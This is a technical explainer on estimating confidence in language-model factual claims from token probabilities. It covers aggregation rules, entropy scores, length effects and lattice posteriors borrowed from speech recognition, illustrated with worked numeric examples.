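# Turning token probabilities into confidence in factual claims, with methods from speech recognition

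## What a token probability measures and what a claim's confidence should say

Confidence estimation is the task of estimating the probability that a machine's output is correct. Researchers in speech recognition, the automatic conversion of recorded speech into text, worked on it through the 1990s, mostly to spot keywords and to reject words missing from the recogniser's vocabulary. The task has returned in a harder form with large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. They write fluent statements of fact, some of them false, and the false ones look just like the true ones. Both kinds of system compute probabilities as they work, but whether those probabilities can sensibly be given to readers as confidence depends on what they are probabilities of.

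A claim here is a statement that expresses one checkable fact. The running example is "The Golden Gate Bridge opened in 1937", which is true. A language model that writes this sentence computes a probability for each token in it, but none of these is the probability that the bridge opened in 1937.

### How a language model produces its probabilities

A language model handles text as tokens, units from a fixed vocabulary that are often pieces of words. Depending on the model, "1937" may be one token or two, say "19" and "37". To write the next token, the network processes all the text so far, meaning the user's prompt and whatever the model has already written, and computes one raw number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the sum of all the results:

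p(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Every value now lies between 0 and 1, and the whole vocabulary adds up to 1. A decoding procedure picks a token, either the likeliest one or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. As Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, set out, the probability of a whole output y given a prompt x is then the product of the token probabilities along the way:

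p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

The vertical bar means "given", so a token's probability is conditional on the text before it. Suppose a user asks when the Golden Gate Bridge opened and the model has written "The Golden Gate Bridge opened in 19". The probability of "37" is conditional on the question, the sentence so far and the "19". Now suppose the model had instead begun, wrongly, "Construction started in 1934 and took four years, so the bridge opened in". The token "1938" might well get a probability of 0.99 because it follows from that text, but the 0.99 doesn't reflect the error in the text.

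*From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026) tested several open models on school-style maths problems, which the models solved by writing out their reasoning and then a final number. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024, got 82% of the answers right on the standard problem set and 35% on a harder one. The average probability of its answer tokens differed from the share of correct answers by 0.17 on the standard set and 0.62 on the harder set. The reasoning has already determined the final number by the time the model writes it, so the answer tokens could get near-certain probability on easy and hard problems alike. That would explain why accuracy and the gap add up to nearly 1 on both sets.

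### How a recogniser scores words

The older kind of speech recogniser, which dominated until neural networks took over the whole job in the last decade or so, had two separate models inside it. The acoustic model estimated how probable a stretch of sound would be if the speaker had said a particular sequence of words. The language model estimated how probable that sequence of words was before anyone heard anything. If the sound fits "nineteen thirty-seven" and "nineteen dirty seven" about equally well, the language model settles the matter. Bayes' rule combines the two, with X for the recording and W for a candidate sequence of words:

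P(W | X) = p(X | W) × P(W) / p(X)

The left-hand side is the posterior probability of the words, which is their probability given the recording. The recogniser searches for the W that makes it largest. The denominator, p(X), is the probability of the recording regardless of what the speaker said. It is the same for every candidate W, so dividing by it cannot change which one is most probable, and computing it would mean summing over every possible word sequence. Decoders, the programs that carry out the search, therefore leave it out.

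Fabian (2008) explains in *Confidence Measurement Techniques in Automatic Speech Recognition and Dialog Management* that scores computed without p(X) are only relative. They can rank candidates for one recording, but a confidence has to be an absolute statement about one candidate. This is the normalisation problem. As an invented example, suppose a clear recording and a mumbled one each yield a best transcript with a combined score of 6 × 10⁻⁴⁰. All the rival transcripts together score 0.1 × 10⁻⁴⁰ for the clear recording and 9 × 10⁻⁴⁰ for the mumbled one. Dividing the best score by the total for each recording gives a posterior probability of 6/6.1, about 0.98, for the clear transcript and 6/15, or 0.40, for the mumbled one, even though the decoder gave both the same score.

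In 2001, Wessel and colleagues dealt with this by estimating p(X) after the search, from the alternatives the recogniser had kept. Fabian reports that the resulting posterior probabilities performed better than the other confidence measures the group compared. But a recogniser always returns some best candidate, even when the speaker used a word outside its vocabulary. If the right words are not among the alternatives, normalising can give a wrong transcript nearly all of the probability.

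Newer, end-to-end recognisers replace this division of labour with a single neural network that directly estimates the probability of the transcript given the audio (Prabhavalkar, Hori and colleagues, 2023, *End-to-End Speech Recognition*). One family, connectionist temporal classification (CTC), outputs a label or a blank for each short slice of sound and adds up the probabilities of all the ways those labels could line up with a given transcript. Another family uses a decoder that writes the transcript token by token, as a language model does, but with a recording in place of the prompt. Each token's probability depends on the earlier tokens and the encoded audio.

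Such a decoder gives proper probabilities over transcripts because a softmax normalises every step. But engineers still combine scores in ways that lose this normalisation. *LLMs and Speech* (Schmitt, Zeyer and colleagues, 2026) compares a large language model that takes in audio directly with the traditional method, which adds the language model's log probability, multiplied by a tunable weight, to the log probability from a CTC model. With the largest language model tested, the traditional method got 5.73% of words wrong on test recordings like those in its training data, against 6.13% for the model that takes in audio directly. The latter did better on average on a more varied public benchmark. The weighted sum works well for choosing a transcript, but it is not the log of a probability, because its exponentials do not sum to 1 over all transcripts.

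### Confidence, calibration and discrimination

Weintraub, Beaufays and colleagues (1997), in *Neural-Network Based Measures of Confidence for Word Recognition*, defined the confidence in a recognised word as the posterior probability that the word is correct, given a set of observations about it. They counted a word as correct if the same word appeared in the reference transcript and the two overlapped by more than half in time. Ma and colleagues similarly define confidence for language models as the probability that the generated answer is correct, given the question and the response. They state that this differs from the probability of the token sequence.

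For generated text, a confidence score is most useful when it applies to a single claim. If a response contains four claims and three are right, a single score of 0.7 for the whole response does not help a reader decide which claims to trust (Abbasli, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*).

A confidence score can be good in two largely independent ways. Calibration is how closely the stated confidence matches the share of cases that prove correct. For example, about 80% of claims scored 0.8 should be true. Discrimination is how well the score separates correct items from incorrect ones, regardless of its actual values.

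Suppose a model makes ten claims, seven of them true. Giving every claim a score of 0.7 is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help find the three false ones. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, use this case to show that calibration is a property of a population of answers. Weintraub and colleagues used this kind of score as their baseline. Their recogniser got about 51% of the test words right, so the baseline gave every word a confidence of 0.51, and they asked how much better an estimator could do by using information about each word.

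If the seven true claims instead score 0.99 and the three false ones 0.95, discrimination is perfect, because every true claim outranks every false one. Calibration is terrible, because a reader who trusts the 0.95 will believe three false claims. These scores are easier to repair than a constant 0.7, because anyone with some checked examples can relabel them, while relabelling a constant score cannot separate true claims from false ones.

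Real scores can also match the true success rate closely without separating correct answers from incorrect ones, or the reverse. In the experiments of Abbasli and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B's rescaled scores on trivia questions missed the true success rate by only 0.013 on average, yet the chance that a correct answer outscored an incorrect one was 0.495, no better than a coin toss. GPT-4's rescaled scores on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around popular misconceptions, had a 0.914 chance of ranking a correct answer above an incorrect one but missed the true success rate by 0.352 on average. Developers rarely publish either figure. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

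### Likely string, likely meaning, true statement

People often use one number for three different probabilities: that the model produces a particular string of words, that it expresses a particular meaning in any wording, and that the statement is true.

Suppose a user asks when the Golden Gate Bridge opened. The model gives the string in the running example, "The Golden Gate Bridge opened in 1937", a probability of 0.35 (the figures are again invented). "It opened in 1937" gets 0.30, "The bridge opened to the public in 1937" gets 0.20, "It opened in 1933" gets 0.10, and other answers share the remaining 0.05. The first three answers all mean that the bridge opened in 1937, so that meaning has a probability of 0.85. Neither 0.35 nor 0.85 is the probability that the claim is true. A reader who does not know the date needs to know how often claims scored at 0.85 are right. That rate might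 be 0.85 or 0.6, and the only way to find out is to check a good number of such claims.

A string's probability depends partly on things unrelated to the facts. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) treats it as depending on the messages a writer might want to convey and on whether the wording is grammatical. Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, gives a medical example in which "urgent review" and "immediate escalation" express the same assessment of a patient. One prompt might give the phrases probabilities of 0.45 and 0.15, while a rewording with the same information might give them 0.20 and 0.40. The most likely phrase changes, but the total probability of the urgent meaning stays at 0.60. In the same example, calibration against known cases turns that 0.60 into a 0.51 probability that the patient's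 state is urgent.

A likely meaning can also be false. Liang and colleagues show a maths question on which a small model's sampled answers agreed with one another and were wrong. Abbasli and colleagues' method scores each claim using the agreement between samples, the model's own verification, or a mixture of the two. On GPT-4o, a model from 2024, its scores came within 0.006 of the true success rate on trivia but missed by 0.412 on TruthfulQA. The two signals were weighted differently between the runs, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Still, Abbasli and colleagues offer a plausible explanation, that the model confidently repeats the misconception and a method that relies only on the model passes the mistake on.

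Wagner and Abend (2025) argue in *Express Your Doubts* that the problem is more basic than bad calibration, because a token probability was never meant to match the chance of being right. Models learn from text, which is a skewed record of the world. For example, they tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow. Training a model to answer questions adds another distortion. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most accurate policy is to predict heads every time, so a well-trained model should give "heads" a probability near 1. Wagner and Abend therefore say that calling the mismatch overconfidence is a category error, and they would rather have the model state its probability in words or figures.

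The argument shows that nobody should read a raw token probability as the probability of a fact, but token probabilities may still be useful evidence about facts. Ma and colleagues found that the average token probability tends to rise over the course of maths answers that end correctly and fall over those that end wrongly, a signal that a separate estimator can use. Stated confidence has problems too, as Wagner and Abend admit. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, a preregistered study of commercial models, Moore (2026) found that confidence exceeded accuracy on average, most of all on hard tasks, while the models were underconfident on the easiest ones.

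In speech recognition, a transcript is correct when its words match what the speaker said, so a properly normalised probability over strings is already close to the probability of being right. The truth of a claim about a bridge also depends on facts about the bridge, so the probability of the claim's wording is not enough to determine how likely it is to be true.

### From tokens to a claim score

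Turning token probabilities into confidence in a claim takes several steps, and speech recognition has a counterpart for most of them. The first is to combine the token probabilities within one output by taking their product, mean or minimum. The next is to add up the probabilities of alternative outputs, which speech recognisers store compactly in graphs called lattices, and to merge alternatives that mean the same thing, so that "It opened in 1937" counts in favour of the running example. Words that can make the claim false, such as "1937", deserve more weight than words like "The". The resulting score then needs correcting against claims whose truth someone has already checked. Last, testing the corrected score on a fresh set of claims shows how well it is calibrated and how well it discriminates between true and false claims.

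## Combining token probabilities within a single output

An aggregation rule combines the probabilities of a claim's tokens into one score for the claim. Speech researchers needed the same kind of rule when recognisers began to output pieces of words, because users want a confidence score for each word.

### The rules on one sentence

Suppose a language model writes "The Golden Gate Bridge opened in 1937" with these invented probabilities: 0.90 for "The Golden Gate Bridge" (treated as one unit for simplicity), 0.60 for "opened", 0.95 for "in", 0.98 for "19" and 0.50 for "37".

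| Rule | Formula | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Product | p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ | 0.25 |
| Arithmetic mean | (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n | 0.79 |
| Geometric mean | (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n) | 0.76 |
| Minimum | min(p₁, p₂, …, pₙ) | 0.50 |
| Product of the date tokens alone | p("19") × p("37") | 0.49 |

The same five probabilities give a score between 0.25 and 0.79, depending on the combination method. For any set of probabilities, the arithmetic mean is at least as large as the geometric mean, which is at least as large as the minimum, which is at least as large as the product.

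The product is the probability of the exact string. Programs usually compute it as a sum of logarithms (here −1.38), because multiplying hundreds of probabilities gives numbers too small for a computer to store accurately. The product accounts for dependence between tokens, but reading it as confidence assumes that every token had to be exactly the one written. That assumption is reasonable for a word in a transcript. But in the bridge sentence, "opened" may have got only 0.60 because the model could also have continued with "first" or "was", and neither would have changed the date.

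Jia and Van hamme (2026), in *Leveraging Beam Search Information for Confidence Estimation in E2E ASR*, interpret the arithmetic mean as the expected share of correct tokens, which differs from the chance that all of them are correct. A claim with four correct tokens out of five is still false if the wrong token is the date.

The geometric mean is the constant probability per token that would give the same product. Its reciprocal is the perplexity, a standard measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. Taking the *n*th root removes the direct effect of length, so using the geometric mean assumes that length has no bearing on correctness. Using the minimum assumes that correctness depends only on the least probable token, so it ignores how many other tokens have low probabilities.

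Entropy scores use more of the model's output, because they measure how widely the probabilities at one position are spread over the whole vocabulary:

H = −Σᵥ p(v) log p(v)

If "37" has a probability of 0.50 and "33" has the other 0.50, the entropy is 0.69 (with natural logarithms). If fifty rivals have 0.01 each instead, the entropy is 2.65, although the probability of "37" is the same. Entropy also does not depend on which token the model wrote. Suppose "37" has 0.98 and "33" has 0.02, and a random draw picks "33". The entropy is about 0.10, which suggests high confidence, but the written token had a probability of only 0.02. Scoring a claim still requires one of the rules above to combine the entropies of its tokens.

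Other scores use more than one token's probability at each position, but not the full distribution that entropy requires. *Functional Entropy* (2026), a study of confidence in computer code written by language models, includes the probability margin, which is the average gap in probability between the most likely token and the second most likely. It also uses an entropy computed over only the few most likely tokens and rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

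### Word scores in speech recognition

Oneață, Caranica and colleagues (2021), in *An Evaluation of Word-Level Confidence Estimation for End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition*, compared three of these rules, the sum, mean and minimum, for combining token scores within each recognised word. They used an end-to-end recogniser trained on 960 hours of read audiobooks and kept its transcripts fixed. They scored each token by either the log of the highest probability in the vocabulary or the negative entropy. Summing log probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities.

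The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) for the log probabilities. AUROC is the chance, in per cent, that a correct word scores higher than an incorrect one.

| Test set | Words wrong | Sum | Minimum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks, clean | 2.7% | 82.4 | 82.5 | 80.9 |
| Audiobooks, harder | 6.0% | 81.8 | 81.7 | 80.5 |
| TED talks | 13.3% | 80.0 | 80.6 | 80.3 |
| Common Voice (volunteers' recordings) | 28.6% | 64.8 | 62.7 | 60.9 |

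In paired significance tests over three performance measures and four test sets, the sum and the minimum both did better than the mean and did not differ significantly from each other. This evidence is a little weaker than twelve independent comparisons would be, because the three measures are computed on the same words. The mean had a slightly higher AUROC than the sum on the TED talks, but it was the weakest rule on the other three sets.

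Oneață and colleagues trace this to word length, since the recogniser makes more errors on words with more tokens. Laptev and Ginsburg (2022), in *Fast Entropy-Based Methods of Word-Level Confidence Estimation*, found the same with another recogniser. Its error rate was 1.1% for words of one or two tokens, 2% for three or four, and 5.5% for more than six. Long words are presumably rarer on average, and each extra token is another chance of error. A product of token probabilities tends to fall as tokens are added, so it reflects this pattern, while a mean removes the effect of length.

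The choice of token score can matter more than the choice of rule. In *Confidence Estimation for Lattice-Based and Lattice-Free Automatic Speech Recognition*, a follow-up on Romanian speech, Caranica, Oneaţă and colleagues (2021) replaced the probability of the likeliest token with the probability of the token that appeared in the transcript. With the minimum rule, AUROC rose from 72.3 to 84.3 on one test set and from 78.8 to 87.1 on the other. No change of rule in the English experiments raised it by nearly as much. Part of the gain comes from the set-up, since one recogniser wrote the transcripts and a second scored them, so a low probability also meant that the two systems disagreed. The experiment is still a good reason to score the token in the output, especially when a language model draws its tokens at random. Among the rules, the minimum did best on one Romanian set, but the sum sometimes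 did better on the other.

### More sensitive entropies

Recognisers often give wrong words nearly as much probability as right ones, so differences between high scores are tiny. Laptev and Ginsburg enlarged them with a generalised entropy named after the physicist Constantino Tsallis:

H = (Σᵥ p(v)^α − 1) / (1 − α)

As α approaches 1, this becomes the ordinary entropy. With their recommended α = 1/3, the formula uses the cube root of each probability, so a competing token with a probability of 0.001 counts as 0.1. They then turned the entropy into a confidence of roughly e^(−H), adjusted to range exactly from 0 to 1.

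If a recogniser with 1,024 tokens gives its chosen token a probability of 0.99 and ten rivals 0.001 each, the ordinary entropy is 0.08 and the resulting confidence is 0.92. The Tsallis entropy is about 1.5 and the confidence is 0.22, so a small amount of doubt at one position produces a low score.

Combined with the minimum rule, this score was 1.5 to 4 times as good at detecting wrong words as the product of the highest probabilities, depending on the recogniser and test set. Laptev and Ginsburg also ran their recognisers on pure noise, so every transcribed word was invented. Thresholds that rejected 5% of the correct words in ordinary speech rejected up to 40% of these invented words.

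The scores are poor as probabilities, though. On the harder audiobook test, the exponential Tsallis score with the minimum rule differed from the true success rate by 0.29 on average, while a linear rescaling of the same entropy differed by only 0.03. Both versions had an AUROC of 85.85, because each falls steadily as the entropy rises and so ranks the words in the same order. The linear scores crowd into a narrow band, which makes it hard to choose a useful cut-off. Laptev and Ginsburg preferred the exponential version because they wanted to sort words, not to estimate how likely each one was to be right.

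They also found that the best aggregation rule depended on the token score. The product worked best when the score was the highest probability or ordinary entropy, and the minimum worked best when it was Tsallis entropy. They concluded that the sensitivity of the token score matters more than the aggregation rule.

### A local score for a global choice

Jia and Van hamme point to a mismatch between the ranking of transcripts and the ranking of individual tokens, which no aggregation rule removes. Many recognisers choose a transcript by beam search, which keeps several partial transcripts, extends each by one token at a time, and ranks them by the sum of their log scores so far. The chosen transcript can therefore contain a token that was not the most likely one at its position.

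Suppose the most likely first token has probability 0.55 and its best continuation has 0.50, for a product of 0.275. The second most likely first token has probability 0.45 and its best continuation has 0.90, for a product of 0.405. The search picks the second path, but the softmax score of its first token is still 0.45.

Such scores have an upper limit. If a token has rank *r* at its position, then *r* tokens, counting itself, have at least its probability. Because all the probabilities add up to 1, its probability can be at most 1/*r*, which is 0.50 for a token in second place and 0.33 for one in third. Most are well below this limit.

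A token that came third might be wrong most of the time, so the ceiling alone doesn't show that the scores are too low. Jia and Van hamme checked the scores against reference transcripts and found that such tokens were right more often than their scores implied, while scores elsewhere were too high. On clean audiobook speech, token scores differed from actual accuracy by only 1.75 percentage points on average, but by 20 points in the worst group of tokens. When token scores were averaged into word scores, the worst gap was still 17.9 points. On Common Voice, which differs from the recogniser's training data, the word-level gaps were 23.8 points on average and 47.2 at worst. They correct the scores with a small trained estimator that uses each token's rank and the scores around it.

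Chat models usually draw tokens at random or take the most likely one, without a beam search, but the ceiling still applies whenever the written token is not the most likely one. In prose, this often happens for harmless reasons, such as a choice between two synonyms.

### Length in generated text

The product of token probabilities shrinks with every token whose probability is below 1. At a probability of 0.95 per token, five tokens give 0.77, twenty give 0.36 and a hundred give 0.006, so a long true answer can easily score below a short false one. *Language Model Cascades* (2024) adds that each conditional probability is only an estimate, and the errors compound as the text grows. It also warns that averaging can over-correct and penalize short answers instead.

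Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, measured how uncertainty scores change with output length in Llama 3.1 8B on translation, school maths and news summaries. Uncertainty based on the product of token probabilities rose with length. Perplexity and average token entropy, both designed to remove the effect of length, fell instead, so longer outputs looked more certain. This is probably because later tokens have more text before them and are easier to predict.

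Whether this is a flaw depends on the task. Translation quality mostly showed no significant trend with length, so any trend in the scores was spurious. Longer maths answers were wrong more often, probably because harder problems take more steps, and longer summaries were slightly better. Vashurin and colleagues therefore fit a straight line that predicts uncertainty from length and subtract the prediction from each score. For maths and summaries, they also fit a line relating quality to length, using outputs of known quality, and add that trend back to the scores. The corrected scores ranked outputs better than the original scores did across the models and tasks they tried.

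A claim can be longer because it says more or because it contains filler. "The bridge opened on 27 May 1937" says more than the running example, so more of it can be wrong. "The famous Golden Gate Bridge, as many visitors know, opened in 1937" adds words without making the date any less likely to be right. Multiplying the token probabilities lowers the score in both cases, while taking their mean can raise it in both.

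### One wrong date in a fluent sentence

We then score a longer sentence, which adds a clause about where the bridge stands, with twenty more tokens at 0.97 each. In the last column, we lower the probability of "37" to 0.05, which should alarm a reader.

| Rule | Short sentence, "37" at 0.50 | Long sentence, "37" at 0.50 | Long sentence, "37" at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
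| Arithmetic mean | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Geometric mean | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Minimum | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Date tokens alone | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.05 |

The arithmetic mean hardly changes when the date goes from doubtful to almost certainly wrong. The geometric mean falls more, because a logarithm gives very small probabilities more weight, but 0.84 still indicates high confidence.

In *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, Varshney, Yao and colleagues (2023) prefer the minimum because averaging can hide one uncertain token. They asked GPT-3.5 to write articles on 150 topics, picked out the key concepts in each sentence, and combined each concept's token probabilities using the arithmetic mean, the geometric mean and the minimum. Their example is a model that is unsure who the president of the USA is. It may give "Joe" a low probability but "Biden" a high one, because "Biden" so often follows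 "Joe". If the probabilities are 0.40 and 0.99, the arithmetic mean is 0.70, the geometric mean 0.63 and the minimum 0.40. The product is also 0.40, since its tendency to fall with length mostly disappears when it covers only the tokens that state the fact.

All three scores helped somewhat in detecting false concepts, and the minimum worked best. The main result, a fall in false sentences from 47.5% to 14.5%, came from the whole system, which used the token score only to choose which concepts to look up on the web and then had the model rewrite the errors.

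The minimum works less well for long responses because they are more likely to contain a rare name or an unusual turn of phrase, which can lower the minimum just as a doubtful date can. If "37" had a probability of 0.99 in the short sentence, the minimum would be 0.60, the probability of "opened".

*Lowest Span Confidence* (Qiao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) averages the token probabilities within each word, averages each pair of neighbouring words, and uses the lowest pair average as the confidence score. One uncertain word therefore lowers the score less than two in a row. Across four open models and four short-answer question sets, this method beat perplexity by about 15 to 18 AUROC points and the plain minimum by 4 to 5.

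Long responses were much harder. On 899 answers, summaries and data descriptions in which people had marked the false passages, perplexity scored 47.3 and the minimum 42.8. Both are below chance, so responses containing errors tended to look more confident than clean ones. The pair rule scored 58.7, which is only modestly useful. On 847 open-ended responses from another collection, perplexity scored 57.3, the minimum 49.0 and the pair rule 59.6, while a method that used the full distribution over next tokens scored 64.9.

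The pair rule also works poorly on the running example. If the bridge's name counts as one word, the pairs score 0.75 for the name and "opened", 0.775 for "opened in" and 0.845 for "in 1937". The lowest-scoring pair contains the verb, not the year. The near-certain "19" raises the year's average, and pairing the year with "in" raises the score further.

*GUT* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar compromise for steps of reasoning. It averages over short sliding windows and then, in one version, over only the most uncertain windows. Any such rule depends on the window being the right size and on the uncertain words being the ones that matter.

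### Errors that later tokens inherit

Scoring only the tokens of a claim can miss an error when the claim depends on earlier text, because tokens that follow from a mistake can have probabilities near 1. Suppose the model writes that the bridge opened in 1933, having sampled "33" with a probability of 0.10, and then writes, "It therefore turned 50 in 1983." Taking the minimum over both sentences would catch the error, but taking it over only the second would not.

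Ma and colleagues computed the arithmetic and geometric means of token probabilities over the answer alone and over the whole response, for five open models on three sets of maths problems. In all 15 combinations of model and problem set, the better of the two whole-response scores was closer to the true success rate than either answer-only score. For Llama-3.1-8B on the standard set, the average gap was 0.05 for the arithmetic mean over the whole response, against 0.17 for the answer tokens. *On Calibration of Modern Language Models*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), describes the same comparison and also finds that the more reliable signals come from patterns across the full reasoning.

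The small gaps on easy problems make the method look better than it is, though. Llama-3.2-3B solved 78% of the standard problems, 26% of the hard ones and 82% of a third set. The average gaps for its whole-response arithmetic mean were 0.12, 0.64 and 0.07. Adding each gap to the accuracy gives about 0.90, 0.89 and 0.89. If the scores were generally too high, as these figures suggest, these sums approximate the average scores, which were nearly the same whether the model solved a quarter of the problems or four-fifths. DeepSeek-R1-8B shows the same pattern, with sums of about 0.90, 0.91 and 0.89. A typical token probability near 0.9 is close to a decent model's accuracy on easy problems, so much of the apparent calibration looks like a coincidence.

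The token probabilities of the whole response can still be useful. On the hard problems, their geometric mean was closer to the true success rate than their arithmetic mean for all five models, though often only slightly. Ma and colleagues take this to suggest that an occasional low-probability step is evidence of a mistake.

Two other methods in the same study run the network again on the finished response. One asks the model whether its answer is true and divides the probability of "True" by the combined probability of "True" and "False". Adding the question to the end of the original conversation, rather than starting a new one, gave similar calibration and required processing 88% fewer extra tokens.

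The other method is Monte Carlo dropout. It switches off random parts of the network, recomputes the probabilities of the answer tokens several times, and lowers the confidence when the runs disagree. On the hard problems, it had the smallest gap for every model. For Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 0.15, compared with 0.62 using the plain answer-token probabilities. The method needs about five extra runs, access to the network, and a dropout rate tuned separately for each model and problem set. The written reasoning stays the same in every run, so the method does not account for answers the model might have reached by reasoning differently.

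## Adding up the probability of alternative outputs

All the scores in the previous section come from a single output, so they take no account of what else the model might have written. The most successful confidence measure in speech recognition relies on those alternatives. It is a word's posterior probability, which is the sum of the probabilities of all the transcripts that contain the word:

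P(w | X) = Σ P(W | X), summed over every transcript W that contains w

Here X is the recording. A transcript counts only if it has the word at the same point in the recording, since a common word such as "the" may occur in several places. P(W | X) is the score of transcript W divided by the total score of all the transcripts the recogniser kept. This total is used in place of p(X).

### Ten transcripts of one phrase

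*Finding consensus in speech recognition* (Mangu, Brill and Stolcke, 2000) gives an example of adding up the probabilities of a recogniser's ten best transcripts when the speaker said "I'm doing fine".

| Transcript | Probability | Expected correct words |
|---|---|---|
| I DO INSIDE | 0.16 | 0.79 |
| I DO FINE | 0.13 | 0.91 |
| BY DOING FINE | 0.11 | 1.22 |
| BY DOING WELL | 0.11 | 1.05 |
| BY DOING SIGHT | 0.10 | 1.04 |
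| BY DOING BYE | 0.07 | 1.01 |
| BY DOING THOUGHT | 0.05 | 0.99 |
| I DOING FINE | 0.04 | 1.11 |
| I DON'T BUY | 0.01 | 0.36 |
| BY DOING FUN | 0.01 | 0.95 |

Seven transcripts have "DOING" as their second word, and their probabilities add up to 0.49. Two have "DO", and theirs add up to 0.29. The same method gives 0.45 for "BY", 0.34 for "I", 0.28 for "FINE" and 0.16 for "INSIDE". The last column of the table adds the posteriors of each transcript's three words, which gives the number of words it should get right on average. This works even though the words depend on one another, because the expected value of a sum is always the sum of the expected values.

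The most probable transcript, "I DO INSIDE", gets every word wrong. "BY DOING FINE" is less probable but has the highest expected number of correct words, 1.22, and it gets two of the three words right. The evidence for "DOING" was good but spread over seven transcripts with different surrounding words. The probability of the running example is similarly spread over its different wordings.

The correct first word, "I'm", appears in none of the ten transcripts, so its posterior is zero and the wrong word, "BY", has the highest. The ten probabilities add up to only 0.79, so about a fifth of the total belongs to transcripts outside the list. Rescaling the ten to add up to 1 would raise "DOING" from 0.49 to 0.62 without any new evidence. A longer list reduces both problems, but a recogniser has far too many possible transcripts to list them all.

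### The forward-backward calculation

A lattice stores the alternative transcripts as a graph. Each edge has a word and a score that combines the acoustic model's score with the language model's. Every path from start to end is a transcript, and its score is the product of the scores along the path. The forward-backward algorithm adds up the scores of all the paths through an edge without listing each path.

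Suppose a speaker says "nineteen thirty-seven" and the recogniser builds this small lattice, with invented scores:

| From | To | Word | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | A | nineteen | 0.6 |
| start | B | ninety | 0.3 |
| A | C | thirty | 0.5 |
| A | D | dirty | 0.1 |
| B | C | thirty | 0.2 |
| B | D | dirty | 0.1 |
| C | end | seven | 0.4 |
| D | end | seven | 0.2 |

1. The forward pass computes the total score of all the partial paths that reach each point. The start has 1, A has 0.6 and B has 0.3. Two paths reach C, so its total is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.36. The total for D is 0.09. The end has 0.36 × 0.4 + 0.09 × 0.2 = 0.162, which is the combined score of all four transcripts.
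2. The backward pass starts at the end and computes the total score of all the ways to finish from each point. The end has 1, C has 0.4 and D has 0.2. A has 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.22, and B has 0.10.
3. For each edge, the algorithm multiplies the forward total at its beginning, the edge's own score and the backward total where it finishes, then divides by 0.162. The edge for "nineteen" gets 1 × 0.6 × 0.22 / 0.162, or 0.81.
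4. Edges with the same word in the same place are added together. "Thirty" is on two edges, which contribute 0.12 and 0.024, so its posterior is 0.144 / 0.162, or 0.89.

The reduction in computation grows quickly with length. A lattice of this kind with twenty positions and two candidate words at each has about a million paths but only 78 edges, and each pass visits every edge once. Real lattices also need rules for grouping edges whose times differ slightly. The recogniser's scores must be flattened before the sum, because otherwise the top transcript gets nearly all the probability.

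### How much lattices helped

Mangu and colleagues used word posteriors to build a new transcript, choosing the most probable word at each position, or no word if that was more probable. They tested this method on 2,427 utterances from Switchboard, a collection of recorded telephone conversations. For comparison, they took the 300 best transcripts of each utterance and picked the one with the fewest expected word errors.

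| Method | Words wrong | Sentences with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable transcript | 38.5% | 65.3% |
| Fewest expected errors, 300-best list | 37.9% | 65.6% |
| Most probable words, lattice | 37.3% | 65.8% |

The other two methods made slightly more sentence errors because they are designed to get more individual words right. In theory, the most probable transcript has the best chance of being entirely correct.

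The lattice's error rate was 0.6 points lower than the list's, and lengthening the list to 1,000 transcripts did not help significantly. When Mangu and colleagues used the lattice's word posteriors to choose among the listed transcripts, the error rate was 37.6%. So half of the lattice's advantage came from better posteriors, the only part that matters for confidence, and half came from being able to build a transcript that was not on the list.

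Lists did worse on radio and television news, where utterances averaged 17 words instead of 8. The list method cut the word error rate only from 33.1% to 33.0%, while the lattice method cut it to 32.5%. Mangu and colleagues suggest this is because the number of possible transcripts grows roughly exponentially with length, so a list of fixed size covers less and less of the probability. The problem is much worse for a chatbot's answer, which can be hundreds of words long.

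Wessel, Macherey and Ney (1999), in *A comparison of word graph and n-best list based confidence measures*, tested posteriors as confidence scores for a recogniser's choice of words in English, German and Dutch speech. Posteriors from lattices beat those from N-best lists, and both clearly beat two simpler measures, acoustic stability and hypothesis density. Acoustic stability counts how often a word reappears when the recogniser changes the balance between its acoustic and language models. Hypothesis density counts how many words compete at the same moment.

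In 2001 the group extended the comparison to five test collections. It measured the confidence error rate, the share of words that a system wrongly labels as correct or incorrect after applying a cut-off to the scores. Lattice posteriors reduced this rate by 19% to 35% compared with labelling every word as correct, and again did better than posteriors from N-best lists.

### Why a language model has no lattice

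In the small lattice above, the forward pass combined "nineteen thirty" and "ninety thirty" at point C because both continued to "seven" with a score of 0.4. This is correct only if the score of "seven" does not depend on any word before "thirty".

Older recognisers met this condition because their n-gram language models predicted each word from only the last few words, typically two. Any two paths that ended in the same few words could therefore merge. *Neural Lattice Language Models* (2018) explains that this limited history made exact sums possible, and that such sums are not possible with recurrent neural networks because they depend on the entire context.

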